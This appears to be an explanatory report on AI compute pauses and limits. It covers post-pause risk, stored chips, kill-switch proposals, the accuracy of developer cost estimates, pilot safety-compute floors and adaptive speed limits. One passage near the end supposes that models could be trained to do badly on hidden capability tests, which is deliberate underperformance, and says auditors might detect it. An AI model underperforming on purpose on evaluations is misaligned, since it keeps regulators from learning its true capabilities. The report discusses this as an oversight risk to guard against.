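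Faster progress after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous. Gan finds that a pause at the very start would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the world would later spend less time at each dangerous level of capability. This assumes that a step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster progress makes mistakes more likely, the pause could raise the risk.

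Stored-up compute is a bigger problem in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than one with no prior agreement. The agreement could hardly make things worse if catastrophe was almost certain without it, but the stored chips could raise the risk a lot if it was only 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept progress slow.

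Unused algorithms would accumulate as well. Under the plan, companies can look for new methods but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country that broke the agreement could start using the banned methods almost at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan for "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Under this plan, if the agreement broke down, compute built after it began would be destroyed, for example by kill switches that the rival controls. Neither country would then have more chips to race with than it had when the agreement began.

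The threat would have a cost even if nobody carried it out. If investors saw a 5% chance each year of losing a $10 billion data centre this way, their expected loss in the first year would be $500 million, and they would want a higher return to cover it. Hackers might also try to use the kill switches. Destroying the chips wouldn't remove the unused algorithms, which would still make chips made before the agreement more powerful.

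A government could avoid much of the problem by limiting chip production from the start. One commenter on *AI 2040* prefers this approach and thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Limiting production would leave fewer chips to speed up a later race, but also fewer to serve customers, so the public would lose more of the benefits of existing models than under a rule that let data centres grow and restricted only research.

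### Whether regulators can trust the estimates

Nearly all the data on what a limit would cost come from developers. A company that opposes a rule has a reason to exaggerate its cost, and one that hopes the rule will hold back its rivals may understate it. A company can do either without lying. For example, Anthropic could change its estimated research share from 66% to 56% by dividing the cost of its shared chips differently.

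Past regulation gives some idea of how wrong cost estimates can be. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared predicted with actual costs for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. Predictions of the cost per unit of improvement, such as a tonne of pollution removed, were better. For rules from the study's two main US agencies, these predictions were too low about as often as too high.

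Many estimates of total cost were too high because the rules achieved less than planned. Either regulators had misjudged what companies would have done without the rule, or some companies hadn't fully complied. Both problems could easily arise with limits on compute. Anthropic's compute spending grew so fast in 2026 that any baseline soon went out of date. And if developers find ways around a limit, it will cost them little but also slow research little, so a low cost is good news only if research slowed as intended.

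Companies' cost estimates can be much less accurate than regulators'. In 1974 the US plastics industry warned that a proposed limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, could eliminate around two million jobs. The government adopted a slightly weaker limit, and manufacturers met it within a few years without losing anywhere near that many jobs.

AI developers' estimates may not be as inflated as manufacturers'. Manufacturers often reduce the cost of a pollution rule by inventing cleaner methods, which serve the rule's purpose. AI developers would reduce the cost of a compute cut by inventing better algorithms, which let them build more capable models with the chips they have left. The more these algorithms reduce the cost, the less the cut slows progress.

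Better evidence about safety research could reduce what customers lose under some rules. Gan asks what it would take to guarantee both a ceiling on risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. No policy can guarantee both if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as his scenario assumes. If regulators can rule out anything below 69%, one policy works, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If regulators can rule out anything below 100%, the loss falls to 4.1%. Paying researchers to measure how much safety work lowers risk could therefore greatly reduce customers' losses, though nobody yet knows how to measure this reliably.

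### Disclosure, pilots and adjustable limits

To learn more from the next pause than they did from those of 2026, regulators would need developers to report how many chips it affected, what those chips did instead, and how late the next model was. Developers would also need to use the same definitions of research, safety work and external inference. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies share how they divide their compute, either publicly or with outside assessors, but doubts that many will do so voluntarily because sharing could help their competitors.

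The project also recommends that the government test the proposals before they are urgently needed, starting with a requirement that developers spend at least 5% to 20% of their compute on safety research. Anthropic may already spend about 4%. If so, a 5% floor would have cost it about $90 million of other compute in the first half of 2026, and a 20% floor about $1.4 billion. A small pilot would show whether the reporting and publication rules worked, at little cost.

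A moderate pilot wouldn't show what a strict floor would cost, because developers lose least by giving up the first few percentage points. They might also behave unusually well during a pilot, or complain loudly about it, in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. Raising the floor in steps and measuring the effect of each step would be more informative. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now, but they all support a moderate pilot.

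Regulators also depend less on developers' estimates when they can adjust a limit. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that knows at least as much as its regulator about whether a technology is dangerous, but cares less about harm to society or gains more from success. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up the technology in each period. The company faces no penalty below the cap, and the regulator changes the cap as it learns more.

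They prove that in their model no other kind of rule gives society a better guaranteed outcome, whatever the company privately knows. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap, it has probably seen a reason for caution that matters to society too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to ask what the company knows, or trust the answer. But it still has to set the cap by weighing benefits against harms, so poor estimates can lead to a poor cap. The model also has only one company, whereas in a race developers might all go as fast as the cap allowed, even if each privately had doubts.

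Regulators would also have to choose what triggers a change in a limit. If they relaxed it whenever developers reported high costs, developers would report high costs whether or not they had them. The AI Futures Project would adjust its floors according to capabilities measured partly by tests that developers can't see in advance. A developer could train its models to do badly on those tests, but the project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the same tasks.

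Changing the limit often also costs developers money, because they reserve compute 12 to 18 months ahead and sign some contracts for a decade. A government could reduce that cost by announcing in advance how it will adjust the limit after each measurement. If a floor rises by five percentage points whenever models pass a stated capability score, a developer can at least estimate what it will owe on chips it may no longer be allowed to use for research.
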